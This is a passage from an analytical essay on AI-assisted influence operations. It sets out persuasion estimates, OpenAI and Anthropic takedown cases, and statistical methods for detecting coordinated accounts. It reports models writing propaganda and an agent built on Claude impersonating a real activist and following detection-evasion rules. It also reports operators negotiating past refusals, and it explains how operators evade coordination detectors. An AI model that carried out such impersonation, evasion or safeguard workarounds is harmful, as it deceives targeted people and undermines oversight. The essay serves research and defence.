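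The lower figure for the net shift applies if suspicion halves the effect, as the warning did. The higher one is close to the 21 points from the overt conversation about basic income. With reach held at a million, the operation changes 5 minds if the other three figures are all low and 6,000 if they are all high. Most of that range comes from the reply rate, which researchers have studied much less than persuasiveness.

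Fake accounts have to find their audience on a platform that is trying to remove them, while an open campaign can text voters directly. According to Wisconsin Public Radio (2026), 1.1 million Wisconsin voters received texts in April 2026 from an AI assistant whose operators supported a liberal candidate for the state's Supreme Court. The assistant introduced itself as a virtual assistant.

Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* reports that ordinary political texts raised turnout in the 2018 US midterms by 0.25 percentage points, or 2,500 extra voters per million people. That is about eight times the 300 in the example, though getting supporters to vote is easier than changing anyone's mind.

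The 300 would also shrink over time. In the levers experiments, about 40 percent of the effect remained after a month, which would leave about 120 people. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the expert study after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which would leave about 45. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, so the AI kept an advantage, but a small one.

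The calculation leaves out everyone who reads a public exchange without joining in, and they may matter more than the people who do. At the earlier rate of about 1.5 attentive readings per conversation, the 3,000 conversations in the example have the same effect as about 4,500 attentive readings. If the original post is read attentively by more than 1 in 220 of the million people reached, it would change more minds than the conversations that followed. An operator might do better to write its replies for the people who are only reading.

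At the model prices assumed earlier, those 3,000 conversations would cost only about $100 if each had ten replies. The main constraint is finding people willing to talk, which is harder when the target population is small. In a coastal town of 20,000, the same percentages would change six people's minds about the wind farm.

The numbers look different if the personas have already earned some trust. Suppose that 20 percent of the town replies to them and 60 percent of those stay:

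20,000 × 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 240

That could decide a local vote. Both of the new percentages are guesses, and a persona might need months of talking about bait to approach them, so the operation would have to keep its accounts active that long.

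## What exposed operations have done with language models

An AI provider can read what operators ask its model to do, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's takedown disclosures are the most direct evidence of how influence operations use language models. The cases from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the skeptics. Operators used models to write in bulk and to do office work, and hardly any used them to hold conversations. But several operations reached people beyond their own accounts, usually through radio stations and news sites that already had an audience.

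### Writing in bulk

The French agency with about 70 fake news sites ran a bulk operation. Anthropic traced the sites to an advertising company called LKM and describes an automated pipeline. The operator's software prompted Claude for articles in a fixed format, with exact character limits and three or four links to other pages on the same site, meant to raise the site's search ranking. Some articles were new, and others were slanted rewrites of real journalism. The pipeline could turn one news story into versions with opposite politics for different audiences, or add politics to a story that had none.

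Anthropic suspects that customers with a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda paid for some of this work. The sites ran 318 articles about Congo, which typically sided with the Congolese government. Coverage of the conflict also helped expose the network. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about it within three minutes of one another, with the tone varying by region.

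Operators elsewhere used models in similar ways. Anthropic reported the Kenyan, Malaysian and Bangladeshi cases in the table below, and OpenAI reported the Philippine one. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is the source for the Chinese posts.

| Operation | Who ran it | What the model produced | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | One person who also promoted retail brands | Batches of exactly 50 tweets praising the energy minister or attacking the opposition | None beyond fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
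| Malaysian election platform | A technology company in Istanbul | Software to run about 1,000 fake X accounts, rewritten news, invented dossiers | No evidence that real communities picked it up |
| Bangladeshi fake news | One person with 29 Claude accounts | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories, for livestreams aimed at rural voters | Videos on several platforms, with no evidence of a wider audience |
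| Philippine comments | A marketing company | Thousands of comments, typically up to ten words long | Fewer than ten likes, shares or replies each, and usually none |
| Chinese posts on data centers and tariffs | For data centers, probably a company working for provincial governments; for tariffs, unknown | Short comments, comic strips and cartoons | Little or no engagement |

The Kenyan operator chose the topics, talking points and hashtags, then used Claude to write many varied posts, telling it to make them look like spontaneous comments. The same template was also used, word for word, to promote shops.

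Anthropic links the more ambitious Malaysian platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, which sold access to it as a service. The platform used census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies on race, religion and royalty. Each fake account went through a warm-up period to make it look real before the operation used it. The software also let operators set how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. The millions of views on the platform's dashboards therefore don't measure its audience.

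Content that gets real views may still not spread further. In 2025 OpenAI revisited Stop News, a Russian operation that used an AI newsreader. Its YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had reshared them or that the media had cited them.

Flooding a discussion is also difficult. The Philippine operators wanted to inundate news outlets' comment sections, and they wrote several hundred comments for one post by the broadcaster ABS-CBN. These made up only one or two percent of the post's roughly 23,000 comments.

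The International Burke Institute, the fake research group from August 2026, had little need for a model to write its articles because it could copy them from elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), ChatGPT wrote posts that promoted the institute's articles, but not the articles themselves. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes credited to the wrong person. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The institute's own accounts had few followers, but related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 each.

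In one batch of AI-written tweets, follower count seems to have mattered more than the text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI later found six of them on six different X accounts. The tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while the tweet from an account with 827 followers got 57. The texts differed and six tweets is a small sample, but wording probably doesn't explain much of a gap that large. Because ChatGPT wrote all of them, the comparison can't show whether AI text does better or worse than human text.

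### A propaganda site before and after AI

Wack and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of AI because they could compare DCWeekly, a Russia-linked site, with its own past. After adopting AI, the site doubled its output and covered a broader range of subjects. In a survey experiment, articles from after the change were as persuasive as those from before.

Publishing more without losing persuasiveness helps the operator, since human staff who had to write twice as much would probably get sloppier. This result is consistent with Graphika's finding that the AI content in nine other campaigns was poor, because older propaganda is easy to match. But a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effect of the new tool from the effects of other changes at the site around the same time.

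The broader coverage may matter as much as the extra volume, because ordinary news makes a site that attacks Ukraine look like a newspaper rather than propaganda. A campaign aimed at Argentina, which OpenAI disclosed in February 2026, took a similar approach. Its operators, very likely working from Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere, used ChatGPT to write short general news stories for Facebook Pages that posed as Argentine outlets. The campaign's actual purpose was to defend Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom Argentine authorities had arrested as an alleged cult leader.

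### Planning and office work

Much of the material operators asked for was for internal use. Anthropic found three Iranian state propaganda institutions using Claude to write operating manuals, persona systems, target databases and schedules for amplifying posts. One of them, the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, used Claude to draft a nine-part portfolio of foreign influence projects for a ministry. Anthropic thinks this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed program office.

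People still did much of the other work. An office in Mashhad ran a "content factory" in which dozens of activists repackaged the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to those services. The office then paid to promote this material on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Anthropic rated the three operations together at Category Three because it saw their content on several platforms, but the channels it named were sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and many of the channels' followers presumably were too.

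OpenAI disclosed in February 2026 that a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations," meaning covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad. One report claimed there were 300 operators in a single province. Others described more than 100 tactics and activity on over 300 foreign platforms.

In October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a report on a campaign that had evidently gone ahead without the model's help. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. OpenAI found some of the campaign's memes on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, where the most popular had 108 views.

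Another update reported more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3 percent) drew more than 300 shares or comments. Staff usually have a reason to make their work look good to their superiors, so a figure this low is more believable than a high one would be.

Many of these operations aimed to silence people rather than persuade anyone, so they could succeed and do harm even with little engagement. The user described provoking a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI checked and found that X had restricted his account. The user also described mass-posting a fake obituary of another dissident, Jie Lijian, and matching posts did spread in 2023. Some reports claimed that targets had lost followers or stopped posting, though OpenAI couldn't confirm all of this.

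A campaign that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates also had a narrow audience. Across hundreds of sessions, Claude received a file of standing instructions that described its mission as helping to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood. The operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, but also had Claude ghostwrite testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council in the name of a real Sudanese rights group. Anthropic couldn't confirm that the testimony reached the people it was meant for.

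Refusals seem to have changed the details of these operations more than their outcome. When Claude identified one of the Malaysian dossiers as political defamation, the operator negotiated milder wording and continued the work. The Takaichi campaign used other tools. The user's reports mention tests of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that an operator can run privately.

These cases bear out one prediction of the transformation view, that small groups and hired firms would run operations that once needed a state's staff. One person ran the Bangladeshi operation, and companies ran those in France, Malaysia and the Philippines. States have kept their staff, who now use language models as a writing aid.

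### The impersonated activist

The operation closest to the personal persuasion that people fear targeted Iranians. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and to its political front, but couldn't verify how much control their leaders had. The operators shared an AI agent built on Claude. Its memory files held approved sources, banned words and rules for avoiding detection, so it could keep producing content without a person directing each session.

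One operator had the agent clone a real activist's personal Telegram account and told it, in Persian, that it was now that person. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. To Anthropic's knowledge, the contacts didn't realize they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operation also analyzed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. On another occasion, the impersonation accounts sent a made-up breaking news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

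Much of this matches the swarm forecast, including the lasting memory, consistent persona and notes on each listener. This also confirms that a provider can detect such an operation from the requests sent to its model.

But this operator didn't have to earn strangers' trust, because it had stolen a trusted person's identity. People are much more likely to answer someone they know, so this raises the reply rate, which was the most uncertain figure in the earlier estimate of how many minds an operation changes. However, a stolen identity comes with a limited number of contacts. To reach thousands of people this way, an operator would have to impersonate many activists, and any one of them could find out and warn everybody. The method would therefore be a poor way to swing an election, though it suits an operation that wants to influence or spy on a few dozen dissidents.

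Anthropic doesn't report how many contacts answered, how long they talked or whether any of them changed their views. It rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale, but that rating covers public posts on the group's own media and its amplifier accounts. Critics of the scale have pointed out that it barely captures private conversations.

### Other replies and dialogues

Operators in other cases did write replies, but mostly used them as another way to post. The Burke Institute's account answered real Substack users and typically asked them to follow the institute. The Philippine operation left its short comments under news stories. OpenAI found no sign that either operation held long conversations.

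In a Chinese operation that OpenAI disclosed in June 2025, one account would post a comment and the operation's other accounts would reply, so some threads that looked like conversations included no outsiders. The operators generated 220 comments for a TikTok video smearing Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist, and the video displayed 199. This is the simplest form of synthetic consensus, aimed at people scrolling past. Two of the operation's videos had a combined 25,000 likes, but OpenAI suspects that many of those were also fake.

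The long exchanges with real people were mostly attempts to get information or money:

- **Researchers and officials.** Chinese operators posing as journalists and consultants used ChatGPT to translate approaches to Western experts, including an offer of $2,000 an hour for an interview. Judging by their requests to ChatGPT, few people answered. In a separate case, likely Chinese operators drafted emails offering paid consulting work to US state officials and policy analysts, and OpenAI found no evidence of any replies.
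- **Informants in Syria.** An operator aligned with the Chinese government wanted to recruit people with access to Uyghur units in the Syrian army. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and played an "expert" who checked whether the deception was convincing. Anthropic describes outreach lasting several days.
- **Victims of a romance scam.** A network in Cambodia bought social media ads aimed at Indonesian men. The ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men on to Telegram. There, a mixture of automated and human operators built up trust before demanding money. The scammers' own records suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, though OpenAI couldn't verify this.

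These cases show that models can already run deceptive conversations, at least with some human help. The operators probably used them this way because a single success was worth so much. A scam victim can lose thousands of dollars, and an intelligence service may need only one informant, whereas one persuaded voter is worth very little. The scammers could also easily find people to talk to, because their ads attracted men who wanted someone to flirt with. An ad for chatting with a stranger about electricity prices would probably attract fewer people.

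The Chinese team behind the data center posts had at least considered this approach. One of its internal reports proposed Facebook personas built around daily life, combined with paid ads and repeated tests of topics and audiences, but the posts OpenAI found did not resemble this proposal.

Anthropic's report describes live conversations with the people an operation wanted to influence in only one of its nine influence cases, that of the impersonated activist. OpenAI's cases from the same two years include no such conversations aimed at changing political views. The operations that these companies caught have mostly stuck to bulk content, as the skeptics predicted.

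### Reach through established media

None of the five influence operations in OpenAI's first group disclosure, in May 2024, scored above Two on the Breakout Scale, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Some later operations spread much further. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two that planted material in real news outlets.

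The first was the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America with an invented leader named Mia Clark. Russian operators controlled it and used it to damage Ukraine's reputation. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center's local employees apparently didn't know this and wrote most of its research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

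They also used it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. In one recording, released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off the water to La Paz. Johnson (2026), *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that the government had to deny it. OpenAI rated this operation at Five, its highest rating so far. An official denial shows that a rumor has spread far enough to worry officials, but not how many people believed it.

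The other operation, the Iranian one with seven imaginary reporters, placed articles in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The articles date from July 2025 to October 2026 and became more frequent after war broke out between the US and Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The operators' social media comments got few likes or replies, and the articles often drew little reaction. OpenAI rated the operation at Four.

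Johnson describes these as the first high-impact campaigns that OpenAI has reported, but OpenAI had already put two others at the low end of Category Four in February. One, the campaign for Rudnev, got some of its articles onto regional news sites in Argentina, although its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. The other placed pro-Russian articles on African news sites. Many carried the byline of "Dr Manuel Godsin," supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found that name on 53 articles but in no Norwegian academic records.

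Here are the ratings of 18 operations from these disclosures:

| Category | Operations |
|---|---|
| One | Kenyan tweets; Chinese posts on data centers and tariffs |
| Two | French news sites; Malaysian platform; Philippine comments; Chinese approaches to researchers; impersonated Iranian activist |
| Three | Iranian institutions; Bangladeshi fake news; UAE campaign; Chinese staged threads; Rybar's tweets; Burke Institute |
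| Four | Radio in the Central African Republic; campaign for Rudnev; "Manuel Godsin" articles; Iranian fake reporters |
| Five | Social Research Center |

Every operation rated Category Four or above got into established media. This is partly true by definition, because Category Four is reserved for operations that mainstream media pick up. But NPR reports that when OpenAI examined the impact of the October campaigns, those that placed stories in established outlets also seemed to have reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

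Anthropic found that operations had the widest genuine reach when state media distributed their content over FM radio, satellite, shortwave and global television. In the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker used Claude to write scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary force Wagner Group reportedly set up and funded. The operator got the same material onto the national broadcaster by offering places in a Russian training program for journalists. The operator also used Claude to draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and to help decide which staff to fire.

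In another case, people producing content for Sputnik, RT and other Russian state outlets used Claude as a sub-editor. The pieces Anthropic could match ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that went out on air. These outlets already had audiences, so the model helped by letting one employee do the work of several. OpenAI similarly says that its October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age."

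The skeptics were therefore right about what limits an operation, but too quick to conclude that AI-assisted operations stay small. An operator who can write a plausible article for a real editor, or a plausible leak during a crisis, can reach an existing audience instead of building one.

### What the disclosures leave out

These cases are not a random sample of operations. They are the ones that a company noticed, stopped and decided to publish, which can badly distort the picture. Suppose that 100 operations use models for bulk posting and another 100 use them for conversation. If the companies catch and publish 30 of the bulk operations but only 3 of the conversational ones, then

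published share that is bulk = 30 ÷ (30 + 3) ≈ 91 percent

even though the true share is 50 percent.

Nobody knows what share of these operations providers catch. A patient operation that talks to a few people looks more like ordinary use than a program that requests fake headlines in batches, and OpenAI and Anthropic can't see an operator who runs a private model. But a conversational operation that uses a provider's model has to send a request for every reply, which gives the provider many chances to notice. Anthropic also says it chose the "most notable and novel" cases it had found. A swarm holding thousands of political conversations would surely have qualified, so its absence from the report is decent evidence that Anthropic hadn't caught one.

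Early bans make operations look less effective than they might have become. Anthropic says it stopped several, including the French network, before they could build an audience. But the French network's commenting accounts mostly date from June and July 2025, and the report covers disruptions from December 2025 onward, so the network probably had at least four months to find readers. That is long enough to judge news sites, but perhaps not personas meant to spend a year making friends.

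The evidence on reach is also incomplete because a provider can't track an operation's text once it leaves the model, and has to search for it on public platforms. Posts that are still online are easier to find than private messages or accounts that a platform has already removed. The operators' own reports fill some of the gaps, but operators may exaggerate to please a boss or a client.

The companies have their own interests too. OpenAI devoted a report to the Chinese posts about data centers and tariffs, although it rated them at the bottom of the scale. OpenAI depends on data centers, and related accounts had attacked it with false claims about stolen ChatGPT data. It acknowledged that the posts hadn't visibly shifted public opinion, but it might not have devoted a report to an equally weak operation against another industry.

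Operators also move between companies, so the number of disclosures doesn't equal the number of operations. OpenAI worked out in 2025 that an operation Anthropic had exposed came from the same actor as one OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after a tip from OpenAI about someone who kept returning to ChatGPT. Each provider sees only the part of an operation that passes through its model, and a ban may just send the operator to another provider.

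When OpenAI's first batch of cases looked harmless, Josh Goldstein, who led the 2023 forecast, warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* that "we should not over-index on OpenAI's most recent report." The Category Five operation two years later supports his warning, even though it succeeded by rather old-fashioned means. When operators run their own models, no provider receives their requests, so anyone looking for them has to start from what their accounts do in public.

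## How coordination between accounts is detected

A well-made persona account can look ordinary on its own, so researchers compare accounts to find groups that behave more alike than independent people would. In one case, six Twitter accounts took turns using seven usernames, including ProTrumpMvmt and AntiTrumpMvmt, in an apparent attempt to collect political donations from both sides. Six unrelated users would be unlikely to trade usernames by accident, though any one of them might change their own.

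Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) describe this case in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* and turn the same reasoning into a general method. They treat "a surprising lack of independence" as evidence of coordination, and many later detectors use the same steps.

### From shared actions to clusters

Researchers start by guessing what the operator needs the accounts to do. If the goal is to promote a website, the accounts will probably link to it, so the researchers list every link each account posted. Two accounts perform a co-action when they do the same thing to the same target, such as posting the same link or reposting the same message. The researchers then build a co-action network, a graph in which two accounts have a stronger connection the more often they perform co-actions. Two accounts can be strongly connected in this network even if they never follow, mention or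 reply to each other.

Simply counting co-actions favors accounts that post a lot. A common alternative is cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for accounts with nothing in common to 1 for accounts with identical habits:

similarity of A and B = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the weight of item i for account A, or zero if A never posted it, and bᵢ is the same for B. Suppose each account posted three links, they have two of those links in common, and every link has a weight of 1:

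similarity = 2 ÷ (√3 × √3) ≈ 0.67

That could mean a lot or nothing, since thousands of unconnected people post the day's top story. The usual correction is a weight called TF-IDF, which shrinks as an item becomes more popular:

weight = times the account posted the item × log(all accounts ÷ accounts that posted the item)

In a dataset of 1,000 accounts, the similarity falls from 0.67 to 0.04 if 500 accounts posted each of the two shared links and 10 posted each of the unshared ones. It rises to 0.99 if the two shared links are rare and the unshared ones are popular.

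*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) uses a different weight, borrowed from research on scientific co-authorship. An item posted by n accounts adds 1 ÷ (n − 1) to the link between any two of them. An item that only two accounts posted adds 1, and an item that 1,001 accounts posted adds 0.001. Matching actions by two accounts also get less weight the further apart in time they are.

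The researcher leaves out accounts with too little activity to judge. Otherwise, two people who had each posted only one link would count as identical if they happened to post the same one.

Analysts then decide which links in the network to keep. Pacheco and colleagues often kept a fixed share, such as the strongest 0.5 percent. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* criticizes such thresholds as mostly arbitrary, and a threshold that suits one dataset may not suit another. A better approach is to keep the links that would be unlikely under a chance model of how independent accounts behave.

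Even then, some accounts will match by chance because there are so many pairs to compare. Suppose that 10,000 accounts each repost 20 of 1,000 equally popular posts, choosing independently. Two accounts share 0.4 reposts on average, and only about one pair in 40,000 shares five or more. But 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so about 1,200 pairs share at least five reposts by chance. Such overlaps are more common in practice, because some posts are more popular than others and people with similar tastes tend to repost the same ones.

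Finally, the researcher sorts the accounts into clusters. After strict filtering, each set of accounts connected by a chain of links can count as a cluster. In a network with more links, an algorithm such as Louvain finds groups of accounts with more links to one another than to everyone else. A person then reads what the accounts posted, because a spam ring and a fan club can form similar clusters.

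In *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), Elmas, Silva and colleagues applied these steps to 4.5 million tweets from 1.5 million accounts. They compared which hashtags, links, words and images the accounts used and whom they reposted. For each signal, they kept only the strongest 1 in 100,000 connections between accounts, which left 541 accounts in 11 groups. The groups mostly relied on mass reposting and copied text, and people outside the groups seldom engaged with the accounts being promoted.

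### What each signal assumes about the operator

A coordination signal works only if the operator behaves as the researcher guessed. Each one also has an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Assumption about the operator | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared links | The accounts exist to send readers to particular sites | People read the same news outlet |
| Shared reposts | The accounts promote a few chosen messages or people | Fans and party members support the same person |
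| Similar text | The operator reuses wording or edits it lightly | A news site's share button writes the post |
| Synchronized timing | One program or team decides when the accounts post | People react to the same event |
| Hashtag sequences | The operator keeps the same targets while changing the wording | An organizer gives supporters a list of hashtags |

Shared links are useful for detecting operations like the French agency's network of fake news sites. In *It Takes a Village to Manipulate the Media*, Giglietto, Righetti and colleagues looked for Facebook pages, groups and public profiles that repeatedly posted the same news link at nearly the same time before Italy's 2018 general election and the 2019 European election.

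The method used the data to set a threshold for sharing a link "almost at once." It took the tenth of links with the shortest gap between the first and second share, measured how long each took to reach half of its total shares, and used the median of those times as the threshold. A page also had to share links this quickly more than four times in the 2018 data, or more than three times in the 2019 data. The method found 24 networks with 82 members in 2018, and 92 networks with 606 members in 2019.

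Setting the threshold from the fastest tenth of a dataset is less arbitrary than picking a number of seconds by hand. However, every dataset has a fastest tenth, so the rule produces a threshold whether or not anyone is coordinating. Requiring pages to fall within the threshold repeatedly reduces false alarms but doesn't show how many to expect by chance.

Shared reposts reveal accounts that promote the same messages, whichever side they are on. In tweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organization targeted by disinformation campaigns, Pacheco and colleagues found one cluster of accounts reposting attacks on the group and another reposting messages in its favor.

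Researchers can compare posts by looking for identical text, overlapping words or semantic similarity, which measures closeness in meaning and can still detect a match after rewording. In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues anticipated that operators might paraphrase their posts with GPT-2, an early language model. They guessed that the hashtags would stay the same, because campaigns use them to reach people interested in a topic. So they ignored the wording and looked for accounts that had used the same five or more hashtags in the same order on the same day. They found 1,809 such accounts in tweets from around the 2018 US midterms.

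The largest group on one of those days contained 404 accounts, all using an app called Backfire Trump. Whenever someone died from gun violence, the app tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf, varying the text. The method found real coordination even though the messages were paraphrased, but the hashtags gave no evidence that any of the users were fake.

Timing is the easiest signal for an operator to remove. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* lists studies whose time windows range from one second to more than a week. Short windows suit accounts controlled by one program, while detecting loosely organized people requires longer ones. Consecutive windows can miss two posts made a second apart if one window ends between them. Overlapping windows fix this but require more computing. An operator can still defeat a short window by adding random delays, so *Coordinated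 link sharing on Facebook* (2025) relies on statistical regularities in how fast and how often pages share links rather than on the exact time of each post.

Operators can also hide coordination by having their accounts like and follow strangers at random. If a detector adds all kinds of action together, enough of these random links can hide the accounts' links to one another. Iannucci and colleagues (2025) keep each kind of action in a separate layer of the network, so random likes don't hide a suspicious pattern of hashtags. Researchers have also tried less obvious traces, such as the app an account posts from and the order of its actions.

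### Finding a faint group in a crowd

Some coordinated groups can't be detected because they are too small, or because their members behave only slightly more alike than they would by chance. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) works out these limits by treating detection as a hypothesis test.

Take two accounts that shared the same link. The test measures the average delay between one account's action and the other's next action on that link. It then scrambles the times 100 times according to a chance model and counts how often the scrambled delay is at least as short as the real one. This gives a p-value, the probability of such a short delay if the accounts acted independently. The test combines the p-values for everything the two accounts have in common and turns the result, *p*, into a score:

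score = −ln(*p*) − 1

Scores for independent pairs of accounts average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Coordinated pairs have a higher average score, μ, which is the signal strength.

Now imagine a grid of scores with a row and a column for each of *n* accounts. If *k* of the accounts coordinate, the scores are higher wherever their rows and columns cross. Finding the operation means finding this block without knowing which rows to look at. Mathematicians had already studied this as the "planted submatrix" problem, and Iannucci and colleagues adapted their results to get two limits:

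no test is reliable if μ < the smaller of √(2 ln(*n* ÷ *k*) ÷ (*k* − 1)) and √2 × *n* ÷ *k*²

fast tests work if μ > the smaller of √*n* ÷ (*k* − 1) and √(2*n*(*n* − 1)) ÷ (*k*(*k* − 1))

Below the first limit, the probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss add up to at least 34 percent for any possible test. Between the two limits, checking every possible group of accounts might work, but there are too many groups to check. For example, the number of ways to choose 100 accounts from 10,000 has 242 digits.

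For a population of 10,000 accounts, the formulas give these limits:

| Coordinated accounts | No test is reliable below | Fast tests work above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

With a signal strength of 5.3, half of the coordinated pairs have a p-value below 0.013, so the accounts must coordinate very closely. At a signal strength of 0.014, a coordinated pair looks almost the same as any other pair. A thousand such accounts are still detectable because they form about 500,000 very slightly suspicious pairs. A large, sloppy network is therefore easier to detect than 20 careful persona accounts in one town's online groups.

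Combining signals should help. Suppose that a group coordinates in *M* ways, such as links, reposts, hashtags and replies, and that the signals are independent and equally strong. When the researcher adds the scores, the average for a coordinated pair rises to *M*μ, but the standard deviation of the noise rises only to √*M*:

combined signal strength = *M*μ ÷ √*M* = √*M* × μ

Combining *M* signals therefore lowers the threshold for each signal by a factor of √*M*. Fast tests on any single signal would miss a group of 100 accounts with a strength of 0.6 on each of four signals, because the threshold is 1.0. Combining all four signals halves the threshold to 0.5, so the tests should find the group.

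Pooling signals helped less in practice. Iannucci and colleagues studied seven kinds of action in 26 known information operations. On average, they could test a pair of accounts on only 1.34 of the seven, because most pairs had nothing in common on the others. Different parts of an operation also used different tactics. Pooling the signals never put an operation above the threshold for the fast tests unless at least one signal had already done so alone. Detecting a careful operation by combining many weak signals is therefore still mostly theoretical.

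The results also depend heavily on the chance model. The most permissive of the four tested treats any clustering in time as suspicious, including clustering caused by people's daily routines. Under that model, 84 percent of the combinations of operation and signal were above the threshold for fast tests. Another model accounts for how quickly each item spread, so people who react to a viral post at the same moment don't look coordinated. Under that model, only 36 percent of the combinations were above the threshold, even though the accounts and posts were the same.

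One study classed 51 combinations of operation and signal as impossible to detect under a chance model based on each account's usual hours. Its search algorithm still found an unusually dense cluster in 47 of them, but only 15 of those clusters contained more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would. A dense cluster in a co-action network is therefore weak evidence that its accounts belong to an influence operation, even when a statistical test indicates that the cluster isn't random.

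### False alarms when operations are rare

In the earlier example of 1,000 coordinated accounts among a million, a detector with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate had a precision of only about 8 percent. To reach 90 percent precision with the same recall, it could wrongly flag at most 100 of the 999,000 genuine accounts, or about 1 in 10,000.

Tests often miss this problem because far too many of the accounts in their data are fake. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, built repost networks from published takedowns. In one network, from an operation tied to the United Arab Emirates, 37 percent of the accounts left after filtering belonged to the operation. The study measured influence and did not test a detector, but on that network the detector from the example would have about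 98 percent precision, even though its error rates would be the same.

The usual way to limit false alarms is to flag only the most extreme cases. Elmas and colleagues flagged about 1 account in 2,800, but nobody knows how many coordinated accounts they missed. Strict filters are also more likely to catch crude operations, because accounts that copy one another's posts have the strongest links.

### Genuine groups that look coordinated

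In some false alarms, the accounts really are coordinating, but the people behind them are who they say they are. *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media* (2021) looked for accounts that used the same hashtags, links or mentions at about the same time. It found the accounts of a news network called 7News, a campaign named "Mexico Without Plastics," and a campaign to reopen an office-transfer service for tax inspectors in India.

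Elmas and colleagues checked the claims in 191 posts that their 11 groups had heavily promoted. They judged 12 misleading, all in three of the groups. Most of the other groups engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. Removing all 541 accounts for coordinating would have silenced many people who were trying to draw attention to a war.

People can also act together without any plan. *How coordinated link sharing behavior and partisans' narrative framing fan the spread* used CooRnet, software that implements Giglietto and colleagues' method, to study links about a doctor who had spoken at a press conference by the group America's Frontline Doctors. CooRnet flagged 1,390 Facebook pages, groups and profiles for sharing links within 71 seconds of one another. But the paper says these connections don't necessarily show explicit coordination and may come from highly mobilized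 communities whose members watch the news and each other.

Pacheco and colleagues ran the accounts from three of their case studies through software that estimates how likely an account is to be a bot. In two of the three, most of the coordinated accounts looked human. Some may have been fake accounts that people ran by hand, and others may have belonged to sincere supporters. Bot scores don't distinguish between the two. LLM agents should make these scores even less useful, since they can imitate human posting habits.

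Giglietto and colleagues tested whether coordinated pages linked more often than other pages to websites blacklisted for unreliable or extremely partisan news. In 2018, 39 percent of coordinated shares led to these sites, compared with 5 percent of other shares. In 2019, the figures were 4.9 and 4.5 percent. The blacklists may have gone out of date, because coordinated pages were still far more likely to appear on a separate list of problematic Facebook pages. Even so, the 2019 result shows that fast, repeated link sharing isn't a dependable sign of bad content.

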